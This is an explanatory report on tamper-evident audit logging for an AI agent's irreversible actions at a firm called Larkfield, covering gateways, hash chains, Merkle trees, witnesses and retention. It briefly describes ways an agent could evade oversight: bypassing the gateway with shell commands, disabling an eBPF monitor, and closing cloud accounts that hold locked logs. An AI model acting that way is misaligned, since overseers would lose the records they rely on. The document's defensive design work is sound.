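A gateway gives the most detailed account of what an agent asked its tools to do, provided that the agent has no way around it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, lists the usual gaps: direct web requests, raw database connections, local files and shell commands. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request with a shell command, so a gateway covering only its registered tools would have missed it. Larkfield has to block those routes at the network and keep the credentials for its most dangerous tools inside the gateway.

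Errico describes the alternative of building the recorder into the harness. It can then capture the user's original request and the model's reasoning, which a gateway receives only if the harness passes them on. But a bug in the harness could affect that recorder too, so it cannot replace a second writer. Errico reports no measurements of overhead. The closest figure comes from the Hearsay proxy, which added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds to each call.

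If staff and the agent share an account, the gateway's log may not show which of them acted. Zhao recommends that the gateway record which program sent each request. Giving the agent a separate account would also help.

An authorization server's log is most useful for showing that an action was never permitted. If the gateway's record shows a deletion and a complete grant log has no permission for it, Larkfield has good evidence that the deletion broke its rules. The grant log alone would not reveal the deletion. It also adds little if the server issues one broad, long-lived token, because the agent can then act many times without requesting another grant.

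The operating system can record actions that bypass the gateway. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a monitor based on eBPF, which lets small, safety-checked programs run inside the core of the operating system. The monitor intercepts the agent's encrypted traffic in readable form and combines it with the system's record of programs and files. It could connect a model's reply with the command that followed, but it could not confirm what a remote database host then did. An agent with administrator rights on the machine might also be able to turn the monitor off.

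*ActPlane* (2026) reports that a related system added 1.9 to 8.4 percent overhead. That system also enforces rules and sends feedback to the agent, so the figure is only a rough guide to the overhead of recording alone. Larkfield could use such a monitor on its own machines, but usually not on the machines of a company that runs the agent for it.

A model provider is outside the operator's control and may already store the relevant data. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, which received replies as a stream, the provider returned only 192 of 268 calls for one and 234 of 316 for the other.

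The researchers fetched the 708 copies within 24 hours. Larkfield would need to do this routinely, because a complaint may come months later. If it ran an open model on its own computers, no outside provider would have a copy.

The receiving institution is the only one of the five that can directly record an effect outside the operator's systems. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a design in which the institution signs a receipt for each request, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. In Figuera's tests, each receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time to make and was smaller than half a kilobyte. The tests did not include the delay of sending receipts to a real public log.

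Figuera acknowledges that no service had adopted Sello in 2026 and that services have little reason to. A service could also collude with the operator, and a log could return 10 valid receipts while withholding another 10. The design mainly protects the agent's owner. In a dispute over bakery-17, Larkfield would hold the key, so its customer could not read the receipt without Larkfield's help.

Every extra writer also creates another copy of sensitive data. Zhao advises keeping only the fields needed to check the rule, and limiting who can access them and how long they are kept. For a payment, those fields might be the amount, recipient, time, account and request number, but not the whole invoice.

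### Second writers for Larkfield's irreversible actions

Larkfield rents its database servers from an outside host and pays suppliers through a bank. Its gateway and authorization server should record all 40 daily grade 4 actions, but Larkfield controls both. The next table shows which of these actions also have a record outside the company.

| Irreversible action | Second writer outside Larkfield | What remains uncertain |
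|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database through the host's control system | The database host | Whether the customer had really left, and who at Larkfield approved the deletion |
| Deleting data with a command inside the database | Usually none; the model provider may hold the proposed command | Whether the command ran and what it removed |
| Sending an instant payment above $10,000 | The bank | Which program used the account, and whether the payment was due |
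| Changing the logging system | None | Whether anyone made an unreported change, and which entries are missing as a result |

Payments have the best coverage because a bank must record them to do its own work. Larkfield can compare every debit on its statement with the gateway's log and the grants. A debit with no gateway entry would show that a payment bypassed the gateway. Staff should get the statement directly from the bank, because the check is meant to avoid relying on the agent for records.

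The host's log is also useful when an automated action deletes a whole database, but the host may have reasons to deny a mistake. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway and its customer disagreed about the permissions and the backups. Larkfield should collect the host's log every day and keep its own copy, so that neither company has to rely on records the other produces after a dispute begins.

Commands run inside a database are harder to cover. The host may record only that the server was busy, while the database's own log sits on a machine that Larkfield administers. Larkfield can reduce the problem by blocking the agent from running such commands and requiring it to delete databases through the host's control system. If Larkfield must allow the commands, it could pay the host to keep the database's log in an account that Larkfield cannot edit.

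Changes to the logging system are the only kind of grade 4 action with no natural second writer outside the company. No bank or customer takes part when an administrator tells a logger to ignore deletions. The outside party that confirms Larkfield's grade 4 entries is not an independent second writer, because it holds only what Larkfield sends. If the administrator changes the logger directly, the gateway may send nothing, and the outside party has no reason to suspect that an entry is missing.

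Larkfield could create a second writer by hiring another company to run the logging system. An administrator would then have to request each change from that company, which would keep its own record of the request. This would cost money and give another firm access to sensitive logs, but the firm would have to handle only three planned changes a day.

An easier but partial measure is to have the logger send a regular signal to an outside party, with an alarm if the signal stops. Figuera suggests something similar for agents that stop producing receipts, but leaves the details for later. The alarm would expose a logger that had stopped, but not one that kept sending signals without recording deletions. To catch that, Larkfield could have someone outside the logging team delete a dummy database at unpredictable times and check that the deletion appears in the log.

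## Making later changes detectable

Once Larkfield's log records the deletion of bakery-17, the company needs to be able to show, perhaps years later, that nobody has altered, removed or moved the entry. Cryptography can expose such a change to anyone who checks the log against something that Larkfield could not have altered.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the logging program computes the fingerprint of each record as

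*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is record number *n*, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so *h*₀ is a fixed value such as a row of zeros. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording the work of AI agents, traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta, who used it for timestamping.

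The next table shows a chain of three records. The fingerprints are invented and cut to four characters.

| Number | Record | Input to the hash | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:14, duty manager approves the deletion of bakery-17 | *h*₀ and record 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:02:21, gateway sends the request to the database host | 7c1e and record 2 | b94a |
| 3 | 10:02:27, host replies that it has deleted bakery-17 | b94a and record 3 | 03d7 |

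If an administrator edits record 1 to name a different manager, a checker who recomputes its fingerprint gets e520 instead of the stored 7c1e. If the administrator also replaces the stored 7c1e with e520, record 2's fingerprint, b94a, no longer matches, because it was computed using 7c1e. Removing record 2 or swapping two records also causes a mismatch.

Nothing follows record 3, however, so the administrator can change both the record and its fingerprint without breaking the chain. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash chain on its own, it revealed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions in the log, missing only those at the final entry.

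An administrator who can write to the whole file can also recompute every fingerprint from record 1 onwards. The new chain might end in 5f88 instead of 03d7, but it would pass every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype took about 48 microseconds to write a chained entry. At that speed, an administrator could rewrite a full day's 100,000 records at Larkfield in about five seconds. Only someone who had noted 03d7 beforehand could tell that the history had changed.

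### Keys that change after every entry

A secret key can prevent an intruder from recomputing the chain. For each fingerprint, the program uses the key to make a message authentication code, a short tag that nobody can produce without the key. But if the key stays on the logging machine, an intruder who takes over the machine can use it to tag a false history.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a cheap way to protect the older entries. An earlier conference version, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the details. In outline, the method works like this:

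1. Before logging starts, the machine shares a first key, *A*₁, with a trusted computer elsewhere.
2. It uses *A*₁ to tag the fingerprint of the first entry.
3. It hashes *A*₁ to get the next key, *A*₂ = H(*A*₁), and erases *A*₁.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with a new key for each later entry.

Nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good hash function, so an intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds *A*₅₀₁ and can compute *A*₅₀₂, but cannot recover *A*₅₀₀. The trusted computer can derive every key from *A*₁, so it can check every tag. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier keys forward security. In *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, Bellare and Yee (2001) studied it for generators of random-looking numbers, which can supply such keys, and included audit logs as an application.

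After the break-in, the intruder cannot change the first 500 entries without detection. The intruder cannot read them either, because Schneier and Kelsey's scheme encrypts each entry with a key derived from the same sequence. With this encryption, the trusted computer can also let an investigator read one entry but not alter it.

The intruder can still delete old entries. The trusted computer will detect the loss when it next receives the log, but it cannot recover what the entries contained. Entries after number 500 have no protection, because the intruder has their keys. Entry 500 is also exposed if the intruder arrived before the machine had erased that entry's key. The machine must also erase every copy of the old keys. If a routine backup of its memory preserved *A*₁, an intruder who found the backup could compute all the later keys.

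Nobody should also be able to pass off the early part of a log as the whole. If the machine stores a readable tag beside each entry, and the latest tag is the only proof of where the log ends, an intruder can remove the last 20 of 500 entries and present the tag of entry 480 as the latest. Schneier and Kelsey finish each log with a closing entry that an intruder cannot insert at an earlier point. This protects a log once the machine has closed it, but an agent's log may stay open for months.

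Forward security assumes that the machine follows the logging protocol until somebody breaks into it. Anyone who holds *A*₁ can produce a complete false log with valid tags. If Larkfield keeps *A*₁, the method protects the company from intruders but does not protect its customers from the company.

### Tagging entries on a busy machine

An entry has no protection until the program has tagged it. This is a particular problem for recorders that log everything an operating system does. If the recorder queues events and tags them later, an intruder may be able to change them while they wait. Tagging each event at once prevents this but takes processor time, and an overloaded recorder starts to drop events.

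In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (ACM computer security conference, October 2025), Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues tested Nitro, a system that tags events inside the Linux kernel as they happen. They ran seven demanding workloads, including a simulated mail server, 30 times each. The next table gives the range of average losses across the seven workloads.

| Recorder | Does it tag entries? | Events lost |
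|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit, a fast recorder | No | 0% to 5% |
| eAudit with Nitro's tagging method added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2% |

The third row shows how much harm adding tagging can do to a recorder designed without it. Nitro avoids most of the loss partly by giving each processor core its own key, so that the cores do not wait for one another, and by moving entries out of the operating system's kernel less often. It performed 10 to 25 times better than the other systems in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times better with more ordinary programs.

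QuickLog2 keeps a single tag for a whole batch of entries, so one changed entry makes the check fail without showing where the change is. Nitro stores an extra tag from time to time, which lets an auditor find a point up to which the log is intact. It encrypts these tags so that an intruder cannot present an old one as the latest.

The workloads were deliberately extreme. Larkfield's gateway handles little more than one action a second, so it should have no trouble tagging each one. But if Larkfield also records every program and file on its servers, it needs to count the events that the recorder drops.

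### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inefficient for a reader who needs to check only one entry. Suppose the owner of bakery-17 wants proof that her deletion record belongs to a log with a known final fingerprint. Larkfield would have to send data on every later entry so that she could compute the chain to its end. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives the size of such a proof as 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events. The paper's prototype, which used a tree instead of a chain, needed 3 kilobytes.

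The prototype uses a Merkle tree. The logging program hashes each record to produce a fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, repeating until only one remains, called the root. With eight records, the first round of pairing gives fingerprints for records 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The next round gives one for records 1–4 and one for 5–8, and the last round combines these into the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the tree. To prove that record 3 is there, Larkfield supplies three fingerprints, which cover record 4, records 1–2 and records 5–8. The reader hashes record 3, combines the result with each fingerprint in turn and compares the final value with the root. If anyone has changed record 3, the two values will differ. The reader does not need to see the other seven records.

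Doubling the number of records in the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A tree with 17 levels of pairing can hold 2¹⁷, or 131,072, records, so a proof for one of Larkfield's 100,000 daily records needs about 17 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes. For a tree of a year's 36.5 million records, the proof needs about 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with everything in a shorter one. Suppose an auditor stored the root when the log had six records, and it now has eight. Larkfield supplies three fingerprints: *P* for records 1–4, *Q* for records 5–6 and *R* for records 7–8. The auditor then calculates both roots:

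- Old root = H(*P* ‖ *Q*)
- New root = H(*P* ‖ H(*Q* ‖ *R*))

If the first result matches the stored root and the second matches the current root, nobody has changed the first six records. If somebody had altered record 2, the current tree would contain a different *P*, and Larkfield could not find a single value of *P* that gave both roots.

Crosby and Wallach designed these proofs for a log whose owner may be dishonest from the first entry, a more demanding assumption than Schneier and Kelsey's. The extra protection needs little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it could have handled a day of Larkfield's records in about a minute.

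The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the right website. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes how anyone can search the logs for suspicious certificates and audit the logs themselves. When a log accepts a certificate, it issues a signed timestamp, and anyone who has seen it can later demand an inclusion proof. According to the IETF's 2021 draft of the same text, if the log does not supply that proof, this is evidence that the log is not working correctly.

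The eventual aim is for browsers to refuse any certificate that is not in a log, which would force issuers to log every certificate. A database host could use the same idea by refusing a deletion request from Larkfield unless it came with proof of a log entry.

### Checkpoints and witnesses

All these proofs depend on the reader having a root that Larkfield cannot replace. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log the operator runs itself may provide tamper evidence, but the reader still has to trust the operator.

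Larkfield therefore sends checkpoints to a witness. A checkpoint might contain the time (10:02:20), the number of records in the log at that time (41,800) and the log's root (beginning 9d3c), followed by Larkfield's signature. The witness can tell how active the agent is but doesn't see the records.

Suppose a witness has a signed count of 41,800 records, and an administrator then removes the newest 30. The other 41,770 still form a valid log, and a new signature on its root would also be valid. But anyone who compares the shortened log with the witness's count learns that records are missing.

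An outside copy also exposes an operator that shows different histories to different readers. Larkfield might give the bakery's owner a log in which the duty manager approved the deletion, and its insurer a log in which the agent acted alone. Each log is internally consistent, so neither reader can detect the problem from its own copy. If both readers compare their copies with the witness's checkpoint, at least one will not match. If Larkfield signed different roots with the same count for the two readers, the two signatures are strong evidence that it kept two histories.

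The count is useful even when the roots match. The Flight Recorder, designed by Bindschaedler and colleagues, fills empty places in a tree by repeating the last record's hash. A tree of records A, B and C therefore has the same root as a tree of A, B, C and C. The records' sequence numbers would reveal the repetition, but with a signed count, a checker can tell the two trees apart without opening any record.

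A witness can also require a consistency proof from the previous checkpoint before it countersigns a new one, and withhold its signature if the proof fails or the number of entries has fallen. It should raise an alarm when a checkpoint is late, because an operator could hold one back while rewriting recent entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues list deliberate delay among the limits of their own design and say that somebody has to watch for it.

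Readers also need to compare their checkpoints with each other. Crosby and Wallach assume that auditors exchange checkpoints and that at least one auditor is honest. If Larkfield's customers and insurers all file their checkpoints without comparing them, two conflicting versions of the log could go unnoticed for years.

The outside copy can be simple. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer to keep a log that an intruder could not erase. They also suggest that separate machines record each other's latest fingerprints in their own logs. If Larkfield and its database host did this every hour, Larkfield could not rewrite last week's records without contradicting the host's log.

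### Whom the reader has to trust

A witness is one of several outside parties that can hold evidence of a log's state. These parties differ mainly in whom the reader has to trust. A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, so no single company can easily rewrite it.

| Outside record | What the reader must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | That the witness will not help the operator replace an old checkpoint | It may close down or lose its copies |
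| Timestamping authority | The authority's clock and signing key | It signs whatever hash it receives, so an operator can get timestamps for two histories and later show only one |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, unless other people monitor the log | The log's operator could also keep two histories |
| Public blockchain | That the network stays available and does not reverse accepted entries | The reader has to know which account belongs to the operator |

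Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is most useful when the two sides in a dispute never agreed on an intermediary. The other options require the parties to have agreed beforehand whose signature or log they will accept. They concede that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor, and that write-once storage with a hash chain is enough for a company's internal audits.

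Even with a blockchain, an operator with two accounts could publish a different history from each and later reveal only the account that suited it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require each recorder to announce its account separately in advance, for example in a signed statement. If one account publishes two conflicting entries for the same period, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. The reader also needs the records and proofs, which the blockchain does not store.

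Larkfield can name a witness in its contract with each customer, so it does not need a blockchain for most disputes. An outsider, such as a person whose details were in a customer's database, has no such contract and may prefer evidence that Larkfield and its chosen witness could not have faked together. *NovaFabric* combines a timestamp from an outside authority with a separate Merkle log for each customer.

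### The Flight Recorder's measurements

The Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and a blockchain. It closes a batch after every 100 entries and builds a tree from them. It then joins the tree's root, *M*ₜ, to the result for the previous batch:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

Only the 32-byte *R*ₜ and a fingerprint that points back to the previous batch go to the blockchain. If somebody removes a whole batch, the next one points to a result that no longer exists.

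The content of each entry is encrypted with its own key, so Larkfield could give the bakery's owner the key for one entry without letting her read anyone else's. But if a court orders Larkfield to hand over the key for a whole batch, anyone who has that key can derive the key for every entry in the batch.

Bindschaedler and colleagues added the layers one at a time and tested each version on artificial logs of 10,000 entries. The last column gives the share of forks, or second histories, that each version exposed.

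| Version | Median time per entry | Size per entry | Edits and deletions found | Reorderings found | Forks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Eight fields in a standard encoding | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With a blockchain | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

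The paper describes the full system as adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, but these are totals. An ordinary log already takes 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Either time is tiny compared with that of most tool calls. The slowest 1 percent of entries took about 30 milliseconds or more because closing a batch includes signing a blockchain transaction. That time does not include sending the transaction over the network.

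Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real runs of SWE-agent, the harness that lost tool calls in the Hearsay study. The full system took about 14 microseconds longer per entry than ordinary logging. The five runs contained only 38 entries, with no approvals or delegations, so they provide little evidence about the kinds of record that matter most at Larkfield.

To estimate the cost, the researchers sent 100 transactions to a test blockchain and measured the computation each used. They assumed typical fees and a price of $2,500 for ether, the currency used to pay them. In batches of 100, recording 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Many of the cheaper networks rely on a single operator to put transactions in order. If that operator fails, new entries may arrive late, but earlier ones remain valid.

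The detection rates come from a single run in which the researchers planted the changes themselves. The perfect score for Merkle trees also depends on the checker having the hashes recorded when each batch closed. An intruder who controls the machine could replace any hashes stored there, and the researchers acknowledge that detecting the removal of the newest entries after a break-in requires copies stored elsewhere. They compared the blockchain only with weaker versions of their own system. The results are good evidence that some outside record is necessary, but they do not show that a blockchain works better than a witness.

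### Checkpoints for Larkfield's irreversible actions

At 512 bytes per entry, Larkfield's 100,000 daily actions would produce about 51 megabytes of records a day. The documents its agent reads would need separate storage. Batches of 100 would give 1,000 checkpoints a day, or one every 86 seconds on average, at a blockchain cost of $2.30.

Waits at quiet times can be much longer than the average. If the agent takes only ten actions an hour between midnight and six, a batch that opens at midnight is only 60 percent full at six. Larkfield's schedule for grade 3 actions limits the wait to ten minutes by sending a checkpoint even if the batch is not full.

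A ten-minute interval between checkpoints is still too long for an irreversible action. An administrator who controls the gateway could delete a customer's database at 02:00:30 and edit the entry at 02:01 to name the agent as the cause. The 02:10 checkpoint would then cover the false version, so the witness's evidence would support it and every later inclusion proof for the entry would succeed.

Each grade 4 action gets its own checkpoint, which the witness signs before the gateway acts. The signature commits Larkfield to one account before anyone knows how the action will turn out or who will complain about it. The gateway also sends the witness a copy of the entry, because a checkpoint alone would only show that a missing entry had once existed.

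These 40 extra checkpoints would add about 9 cents a day even at the Flight Recorder's blockchain prices. Larkfield should probably send another checkpoint immediately after each outcome, since somebody could otherwise change a recorded failure to a success before the next scheduled checkpoint. That would bring the extra cost to about 18 cents a day.

A witness that answers within five seconds suits this better than the Flight Recorder's blockchain, which lets the agent continue while the transaction is processed. Larkfield could still publish one checkpoint a day on a blockchain. If the witness closed down or later helped Larkfield replace the witness's copies, the daily checkpoint would limit any rewriting to records made since the last publication.

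### When trusted hardware helps

Special hardware can protect entries that have not yet reached an outside party. Schneier and Kelsey's method reveals deletions but can't prevent them, and they note that prevention requires something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. Zhao and colleagues describe newer systems that send each event straight to a device that cannot overwrite data, or isolate the log in protected memory. The program usually has to wait for each entry to be recorded, which slows busy machines, and most cloud customers cannot install such equipment.

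This kind of hardware is most useful for a machine that may be out of contact when something goes wrong. During a long network failure, for example, the chemical pump controller's protected memory may hold the only evidence for several hours. The forward-secure method also suits this controller because it protects old entries until the connection returns.

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a fingerprint of the program it is running. If Larkfield ran its gateway in one, a customer could compare that fingerprint with the published version of the gateway's software and have some evidence that Larkfield had not switched off the recording of deletions. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose this but have not built it. They warn that somebody might steal the signing key or find a weakness outside the protected part. The gateway would still miss any action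 that bypassed it.

Crosby and Wallach point out that trusted hardware has to withstand an attacker with complete physical access to it, whereas their proofs depend on simpler assumptions. Larkfield runs its software on ordinary servers with a good connection to its witness. It would probably gain more from adding a second witness than from buying trusted hardware.

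## Keeping the record for its full term

A second witness would also hold another copy of Larkfield's most important entries, which may be more useful than its signature. Suppose an administrator erases everything about bakery-17 in the third year. The witness's checkpoint shows that records are missing, and the witness still has the intent that the gateway sent it before the deletion. But the support ticket that the agent read was stored only by Larkfield. So the owner can prove that evidence is missing, but she can't find out why the agent thought she had closed her account.

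Records can also be lost without any dishonesty, such as when someone closes a cloud account that looks unused or a supplier withdraws the database that holds the log. Whether Larkfield can prevent such losses depends on how it stores its records and who controls the copies.

### Storage that refuses to delete

Cloud providers offer write-once storage, which brokers have long known from Rule 17a-4, as a lock on stored files. Staff can undo the lock under one setting but not under the other. Amazon Web Services' *Locking objects with Object Lock*, Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock* and Microsoft's guide to immutable storage on Azure explain who can still get round the lock.

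| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker setting | Governance mode: staff with a special permission can shorten the term or delete the file | Unlocked policy: staff can shorten or remove it | Unlocked policy: staff can shorten or remove it |
| Stronger setting | Compliance mode: no user can shorten the term, including the account's root user | Locked policy: no user can shorten it | Locked policy: no user can shorten it |
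| Remaining way out | Closing the whole account | Lifting the block on deleting the project, which a project owner can do | Leaving the bill unpaid, after which the contract's ordinary data terms apply |

The weaker setting is easy to override by accident. AWS's web console sends the override with every delete request by default, so an administrator with the special permission who clicks "Delete" will delete a locked file. Larkfield should use the weaker setting only for testing.

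The stronger setting also makes mistakes permanent. If somebody types 70 years instead of 7, neither Google nor Microsoft will reject it, because they allow terms of up to 100 and 400 years respectively, and nobody can correct it afterward. A second person should check the number before anyone applies the lock.

Only the root user can close a standalone AWS account, and only through the website. But many companies group their accounts into an organisation, whose administrators can close a member account with a single command, according to AWS. An agent that found the right credential could close the account that holds a locked log, even though it could not delete any entry in the log. AWS limits how many member accounts an organisation can close in 30 days, but the limit is never below ten, so the agent could close three accounts holding copies of the log on the same afternoon.

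Larkfield would then have 90 days to get the accounts reopened before AWS deleted their contents. It would notice at once if the account with this week's log had closed, because new entries would fail. An archive of older years receives no new entries, so somebody has to try opening it much more often than every 90 days.

A lock also doesn't guarantee that a reader will find the right file. When a program sends AWS an ordinary delete request for a locked file, AWS reports success and adds a marker that hides the file. The locked version still exists, but anyone who asks for the file by name gets nothing. An intruder could also upload a false version under the same name, and readers would get that version by default. Larkfield should give the witness the version number of each log file, so that investigators can request the original.

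On Azure, container locks are the better choice for audit records because Microsoft logs who changed a policy that covers a whole container, which is a top-level folder, but doesn't log changes to locks on single versions of a file. However, Larkfield can extend a container lock only five times. According to Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*, the term runs from the last addition to a file, so a file with a 90-day lock that receives entries for 10 days stays locked for 100. If Larkfield wrote to one file for years, its earliest entries would stay locked long past their term. Starting a new file each day avoids this.

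All three providers also offer a hold with no end date, for records that somebody may need in a dispute. On AWS, any user with permission to place a legal hold can also remove it, even though that hold is the record's only protection once the ordinary term ends.

### Copies and the people who control them

Suppose Larkfield keeps three copies of its log, and each has a 1 percent chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three that year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose one administrator account controls all three, and there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that an intruder, an agent or a careless employee uses it to destroy them all. The chance of losing all three is then 0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001), or about one in a thousand.

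| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|
| Three independent copies | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three copies under one administrator account | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Four copies under one administrator account | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Three copies, one of them under separate administration | About 1 in 91,000 |

Adding a fourth copy under the same account barely reduces the risk, while moving one of the three existing copies to someone else's control cuts it by a factor of about 90, at little extra cost. Even if Larkfield kept all its 512-byte entries for seven years, the log would take up only about 130 gigabytes.

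These figures assume that Larkfield replaces any lost copy by the end of each year. If nobody checked the copies for seven years, each would have a 6.8 percent chance of being lost, and the chance of losing all three would be about 1 in 3,200, even with no shared account. With yearly replacement, the chance of losing all three over the same seven years would be about 1 in 143,000.

Separate administration has to cover payment as well as passwords. If Larkfield's finance department pays for all three accounts with one card, an expired card could affect every copy. An auditor or the witness could open and pay for its own account to hold the third copy, and let Larkfield's staff add records but not delete them. The location of the records matters too. Trails in CloudTrail, AWS's record of activity in customers' accounts, continue after an account closes and can show who deleted what at the end.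 But AWS warns that if a trail delivers its entries to storage in the same account, that storage disappears with the account.

For the accounts that Larkfield does control, its rule that a second person approves logging changes should also cover lifting a hold or closing an account. Larkfield could enforce this by giving the root user's password to the finance director and the device that generates its login codes to an outside lawyer. The two should not report to the same manager, because that manager could instruct both to help remove a record. Larkfield also needs a replacement for each of them, because a lost device could lock it out of its own evidence.

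Encryption adds another shared weakness, because three encrypted copies are useless if their only key was on a server that failed. The encryption key therefore needs its own copies, stored away from the systems that the log describes. The signing key should be kept outside the gateway, in a separate device that signs what the gateway sends without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the gateway can then get false entries signed only until Larkfield regains control, whereas one who stole the key could go on signing them indefinitely.

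### How long a dispute can take to appear

A record should be kept until after the last day on which someone could bring a claim that depends on it. English law gives most people six years from the breach to sue over a contract. Someone who starts a claim on the last day usually has another four months to deliver the papers to a defendant in England or Wales. Larkfield's six-year term for grade 4 records is therefore slightly too short if English law governs its contracts, because routine deletion could destroy the evidence before the company hears about the claim. Seven years would leave a reasonable margin.

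Some limitation periods start only when the claimant finds out what happened. In Germany the ordinary period is three years, counted from the end of the year in which the claimant learned of the facts or should have done. Suppose the agent deletes a German customer's old accounts in March 2027, and she discovers this during a tax inspection in November 2030. She can sue until the end of 2033, six years and nine months after the deletion. A record kept for only six years would have expired in March 2033.

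For such a rule, Larkfield can add three periods: the longest likely delay before discovery, the time the law then allows for a claim, and a margin for the papers to arrive. A supplier who has not been paid will complain within weeks, but Larkfield might discover a duplicate payment only at its annual audit. Many laws also set an outer limit, often ten years in Germany, which caps the first two periods combined. Archives that customers rarely open need a term close to that cap.

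Some legal minimums, such as the EU AI Act's six months, are much shorter than this. Others are counted from a later event. EU anti-money-laundering rules require firms to keep identity and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026). AWS's locks can be used to meet such a rule, because they can hold a file until the customer reports the event and then for a set number of years. If nobody reports it, the file stays locked indefinitely.

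A model provider's copy is likely to disappear first. Providers have commonly kept business customers' traffic for about 30 days by default, and some agree to keep none. These terms differ between products and change often, so Larkfield's own daily download is the safer source, and Larkfield should check the current terms before relying on the provider's copy.

Larkfield's grades create a similar problem inside the company. Deleting bakery-17 is a grade 4 action, so its entry has a long term, but the agent's reading of the support ticket is a grade 1 action, whose entry expires after six months. By the time the owner complains, Larkfield may still have the record of the deletion but not of the step that explains it. The gateway should extend the term of every entry from a task that includes a grade 4 action, and of any grants and host logs needed to check those entries.

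### Signatures, formats and services that expire

Files that survive for seven years may still be hard to verify. Readers usually check a signature against a certificate, which links a public key to its owner for a few years at most. If Larkfield signed an entry in 2027 and its certificate expired in 2029, a reader in 2033 needs evidence that Larkfield signed before the certificate expired. Otherwise, someone who obtained the old private key in 2031 could have written the entry and dated it 2027. A timestamp from an outside authority settles this if Larkfield also stored the certificate and proof that nobody had cancelled it at the time.

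Hash functions weaken too. In 2017, researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, a function that many systems had relied on for two decades. Their method lets an author prepare two versions of a record in advance, register the hash they share and later show whichever version suits, although it does not let a stranger forge a match for an existing record. This is serious for audit records because the author may be the party under suspicion.

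RFC 4998, an Internet standard from 2007, describes how to renew old evidence before its cryptography fails. It has two procedures:

- If only the old timestamp's signature is becoming weak, the archive gets a new timestamp that covers the old one. Nobody needs to open the records.
- If the hash function is becoming weak, the archive hashes the records again with a stronger function, together with their earlier timestamps, and gets a new timestamp for the result.

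Suppose Larkfield timestamps an entry in 2027 and renews the timestamp in 2031. A reader in 2034 first checks the 2031 timestamp, which is still sound. It proves that the 2027 timestamp existed in 2031, before anyone could have forged it, and the 2027 timestamp in turn proves that the entry existed in 2027. A single timestamp can cover the root of a Merkle tree, so renewing millions of entries takes little more work than renewing one. But renewal after the old method has failed proves little, because a forger could have renewed a false version too. Someone therefore has to be responsible for following news about the algorithms' security, so that timestamps are renewed in time.

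The second procedure also needs the original content. If Larkfield keeps only fingerprints in its log, hashing the log again protects the fingerprints, but their link to the documents still depends on the old function. Larkfield therefore has to hash the documents again while it still holds them.

Entries can also become unreadable, which is a more ordinary kind of loss. A reader in 2034 may have the bytes of an entry but no program that can read them, or may not know that "status 4" meant "approved". Larkfield should store the format's description and the checking program beside the log, and have somebody who didn't write either of them try to read an old entry every year. If it converts entries to a newer format, it has to keep the originals, because the converted bytes have different hashes.

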